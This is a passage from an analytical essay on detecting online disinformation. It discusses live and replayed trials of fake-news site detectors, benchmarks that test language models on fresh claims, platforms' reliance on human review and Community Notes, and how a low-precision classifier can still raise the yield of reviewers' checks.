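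The rarity of disinformation sites could explain the whole drop, because the live precision depends on prevalence and the laboratory AUC doesn't. Suppose the detector caught 90% of disinformation sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, which would be plausible for an AUC of 0.95. Its precision would be only 5% if about one site in 340 were a disinformation site. The trial therefore shows that most of the flags were wrong, but not that the detector had become worse at ranking sites.

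The trial shows even less about the disinformation sites the detector missed. If one in 1,000 of the sites it classified as "everything else" were disinformation, a sample of 100 would probably contain none of them. Across more than a million sites, the detector could still have missed over 1,000.

In *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*, Chen and Freire (2020) looked for new fake news sites by following the people who share links. They collected 24 hours of tweets about the impeachment of Donald Trump, starting on 29 October 2019, and then up to 200 earlier tweets from each of the 39,230 accounts involved. The tweets linked to 4,042 domains. The system connected domains shared by largely the same people and kept the largest connected group, which contained 2,238 domains. A classifier then scored each domain by the layout and writing style of its pages.

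The classifier had an accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.97 on its training data, which contained about 14,000 pages from only 137 sites. Chen and Freire don't mention keeping each site's pages together when they split the data, so source leakage may have raised both figures. On the live tweets, the system had a "partial precision" of 0.24 and a "partial recall" of 0.37, which Xiao and Mayer cite as a significant drop in performance.

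The drop is smaller than it looks, because partial precision counts a flag as correct only if Media Bias/Fact Check had already given the site a poor or mixed rating. A correct flag on an unrated site counts as an error. Only 31% of the newly discovered sites had ratings. Among the rated sites that the system called fake, 76% had a mixed rating or worse. Since 31% of 76% is about 24%, missing ratings can account for nearly all of the difference between 76% and the published partial precision of 0.24. The 76% figure is generous, since well over half of those sites had mixed ratings.

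Chen and Freire also read the 20 highest-scoring sites that had no rating. They judged six to be fake, six mixed and two reliable. Four were irrelevant, including a personal blog, and they couldn't decide about the other two. Six fake sites in 20 checks is a good rate for a fact-checker looking for leads. The sharing network helped to achieve this rate, since without it partial precision was 0.16 at the same threshold, although partial recall was higher, at 0.48.

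Neither trial tested whether a detector can find disinformation campaigns. A site in either study's fake class could belong to a government, a hoaxer or somebody selling advertisements, and finding out which would take a separate investigation.

### Replaying the 2016 election

Replaying old data takes fewer resources than a live trial and can reproduce part of its difficulty. *Leveraging Exposure Networks for Detecting Fake News Sources* (Reuben, Friedland and colleagues, 2024) used tweets from August to November 2016 that a panel of 16,442 American voters had posted or could have seen. The tweets linked to 1,505 rated news sources, 293 of them fake.

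In the "offline" test, the team divided the sources into training and test sets by cross-validation. In the "online" test, they moved through the campaign two weeks at a time. At each step, the detector had labels for the sources that had already appeared and had to classify about 40 new ones. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision:

| Information about each source | Offline | Online |
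|---|---|---|
| Words in the posts that link to it | 0.766 | 0.623 |
| Language-model representation of those posts | 0.778 | 0.685 |
| Which users could have seen it | 0.692 | 0.726 |
| Age, gender, state and party of those users | 0.642 | 0.710 |
| All features | 0.792 | 0.740 |

Text was the best evidence offline, but it lost 12% to 19% of its score online. The most useful words included "wikileaks" and "bombshell", which come from that autumn's news stories. Information about the audience held up much better, and its score even appeared to improve. That improvement may not be real, because the score also depends on the share of fake sources among those tested, which can differ between the two tests.

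Fake sources tended to have older and more Republican audiences, and the audience's average age was the most important feature in the offline test. Judging a source by its audience could therefore make a new conservative site with older readers look suspicious, even if its reporting was accurate, and make a campaign aimed at young left-wing voters look harmless.

Reuben and colleagues also tested which sources fact-checkers should label when they can label only a limited number. The detector started with 100 labelled sources and received 40 more labels in each round. It improved fastest when fact-checkers labelled the sources it classified with the least confidence. After four rounds, with 260 labels, it scored 0.790, compared with 0.805 when it had about four times as many. Labelling the sources most likely to be fake produced a worse detector than labelling sources at random, and labelling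 the most popular sources was no better than random.

In practice, a team that checks the likeliest fakes finds more of them now, but its detector improves less on the doubtful cases that will come later. The team could reserve some of its checks for doubtful cases.

### Fresh claims and web search

Another reason to test language models on fresh material is that their training text may contain the answers to older tests. Two benchmarks from 2026 were designed to stay current, but they get their claims in very different ways.

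For *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 events from Google News in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, and human reviewers checked and corrected them. Roughly a third of the claims are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. The models being tested receive evidence that was available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after it, and don't search the web themselves. The dataset keeps only page titles, source names and dates.

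Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best average score. It classified 82.1% of claims correctly with evidence from up to three days after the event, 79.8% with evidence up to the day of the event, and 52.3% with evidence from before the event. Xu and colleagues warn that verdicts made with only pre-event evidence are often guesses based on how plausible a claim sounds.

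They also scored the models a second way, counting "ambiguous" as the correct answer whenever the available evidence couldn't settle a claim. Before the event, that was true of 3,698 of the 4,392 claims, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84.2% of the time. None of the 18 models in the main results beat that, and the highest accuracy was 82.8%. The models were somewhat able to pick out the few claims that the early evidence could settle. GPT-5.2 had the best macro F1, at 64.2, compared with about 30 for always answering "ambiguous". But several models gave firm verdicts with almost no evidence, which is the usual situation when a campaign launches a new story.

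*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) draws its claims from false and misleading posts on X and the corrections volunteers wrote for them through Community Notes. X makes a note public only if enough contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned helpful notes from 2025 and the posts they addressed into 15,992 separate claims about politics or finance, in five languages. A claim is labelled false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it. Each claim has a date, and the most recent ones in each language and subject form the test set. In an audit by the team, 90.3% of the labels agreed with an independent check of the facts, so even a perfect fact-checker would disagree with about one label in ten.

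Three of the ten models could search the web. These are their macro F1 scores:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Web search raised each model's score by at least 10 points over its best result without search. Reasoning without evidence was less dependable, and it made Gemini and both versions of Qwen worse, though in some cases only slightly. The gains from search also varied by language. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6 on Japanese financial claims but 59.5 on French ones, although the French test set had only 106 claims.

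The models probably had an easier task than a moderator would have. They ran at least several months after most of the claims had spread, so a search could find fact-checks that didn't exist when the posts were new. Giving the models the links cited in the notes raised Grok's score by only about 2 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, and didn't improve Gemini's.

Neither benchmark compares events from before and after a model's training. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies that do. One found a decline after the training cut-off, one found no abrupt drop and one found a decline only for true claims. He, Cheng and colleagues argue that a claim's date is a poor guide, because many new claims concern old facts. One rumour from November 2025 was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it using two older facts, that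 he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

To find such claims, He and colleagues had six models write fact-checks from memory and compared their evidence with that in published fact-checks. The test covered 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims seemed answerable from memory. These percentages are rough, since the two main similarity measures agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of the claims in a sample.

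The models then checked all the claims with web search. Their macro F1 was 2 to 11 points lower on the claims they couldn't answer from memory. On the 154 claims that were unfamiliar to all six models, the best macro F1 was 55.9. The highest accuracy was 63.6%, lower than the 68% that always answering "refuted" would have achieved. This test had three verdicts instead of two and used a different search system, so its scores aren't comparable with those on CommunityFact.

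A platform could accept a model rejecting the Senate rumour using information from its training data. But a story invented for a new campaign, such as a luxury purchase by a foreign president, can't have been in that data, so the results on the 154 unfamiliar claims are a better guide to how well models detect such fabrications. All these tests used models released before the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

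None of the three datasets labels campaign material. LiveFact contains none, since a language model wrote its claims. CommunityFact may include posts by campaign accounts, but its labels record only whether the claims are true. It also excludes notes about images and videos, so it can't test whether a model detects the staged videos that Storm-1516 often used to begin its operations. A model could classify every item in these datasets correctly and still fail to flag any of the accurate crime reports that the Internet Research Agency reposted through its fake local news accounts.

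### How platforms and fact-checkers find false posts

Platforms rely on people to detect misinformation much more than the research literature suggests. Xiao and Mayer describe this work as largely manual, with users reporting posts and moderators reviewing them. In October 2023, Twitter's former head of trust and safety wrote that detecting misinformation at scale remained a hard problem with no general automated solution. Twitter had said in 2021 that a team of investigators checked by hand whether suspicious accounts were bots.

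Software mostly applies human decisions to more posts. After a person has judged a post, a program can search for others like it. The program only has to decide whether two posts make the same claim, which is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true. Matching can't help until somebody has judged the first post. The program must also recognise reworded copies and distinguish posts that repeat a claim from posts that debunk it.

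Other programs help decide what people should look at first. Some research systems pick out statements worth checking and leave the verdict to fact-checkers. In 2017, Facebook introduced a way for users to flag false news, and Reuben and colleagues note that such flags may affect which stories reach fact-checkers. Organisations that rate publishers tend to begin with the most popular ones. NewsGuard claims that its ratings cover 95% of people's engagement with news in several large markets, but they would almost certainly not cover a site that a campaign opened last week.

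Community Notes relies on volunteers to judge posts. Singh and colleagues cite research that found the notes reduce engagement with misleading posts and make readers' beliefs more accurate. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but a post that divides the sides may never get one. Ratings also take time to settle, and the CommunityFact team left about three months between the last notes it used and the archive from which it took their ratings. Notes correct what a post claims, so they offer little protection against a deceptive account that posts accurate stories.

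In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme and adopt a system similar to Community Notes. Xiao and Mayer present this as one of several developments that should lower expectations of automated detection. It is weak evidence, because both the old programme and its replacement depend on human judgement, so Meta could have made the change however well detectors worked.

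Politics is another explanation. The Associated Press report that Xiao and Mayer cite is headlined "Meta eliminates fact-checking in latest bow to Trump". There are also commercial reasons, since professional fact-checking is slow and expensive and fact-checkers increasingly face lawsuits, while volunteers write notes for free. The technical limits of detectors help to explain why platforms still need people, but politics and cost probably have more influence on which people they choose.

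By 2026, language models had taken over some of the checking, with no platform moderator involved. Singh and colleagues report that X users increasingly ask Grok, in public threads, whether a claim is true. Because the replies are public, a mistaken one can spread the falsehood further. Grok 4.3 had the best score on CommunityFact, 83.8, but a model with that score could still make many mistakes in public.

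### What a weak classifier adds to human review

A detector that is wrong about 95% of the sites it flags would do great damage if a platform blocked them all automatically. Hounsel and colleagues nevertheless considered their detector precise enough to use, because a person could quickly discard the false alarms.

The trial didn't measure how many disinformation sites reviewers would have found without the detector, so it doesn't show how much the detector helped. If one site in 1,000 was a disinformation site, a reviewer who chose sites at random would find an average of 0.1 per 100 checks. A reviewer who checked the sites the detector flagged would find 5 per 100, fifty times as many.

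The same reasoning applies to posts from a campaign. Take a deliberately poor detector that catches only half of the campaign's posts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts belong to the campaign, it flags 500 of those and 4,950 others. About 9% of its flags are correct, so a team finds about 9 campaign posts per 100 checks, compared with 1 if it picks posts at random. The gain depends on how common the campaign's posts are:

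| Campaign's share of posts | Found per 100 random checks | Found per 100 checks of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 53 |
| 1% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |

When campaign posts are rare, the detector multiplies the yield by roughly its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which here is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. A team that can't check all 5,450 flagged posts can start with the ones that score highest. If the detector ranks posts well, the yield among those should be higher still.

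Random checking is a weak baseline, though, because real reviewers already have user reports and tips from other investigators. A detector is worth using only if it adds to those. The ranking also steers reviewers away from the kinds of posts the detector has been trained to score low. In the example, half of the campaign's posts never enter the queue, and if they differ systematically from the half that does, the team may never learn that they exist.

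Reviewers also have to be able to recognise a campaign item. They can check a website posing as a local newspaper by looking for the newspaper's office and staff, but it may be impossible to tell that a single post accurately reporting a burglary is part of a campaign. Ranking accounts or websites will therefore often be more useful than ranking posts, because a reviewer can examine an account's history and connections.

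A single correct lead can uncover far more than one item, as when VIGINUM traced the whole Pravda network from one website. A detector that produced one such lead in every 100 checks would have very low precision but could still save investigators a lot of work.
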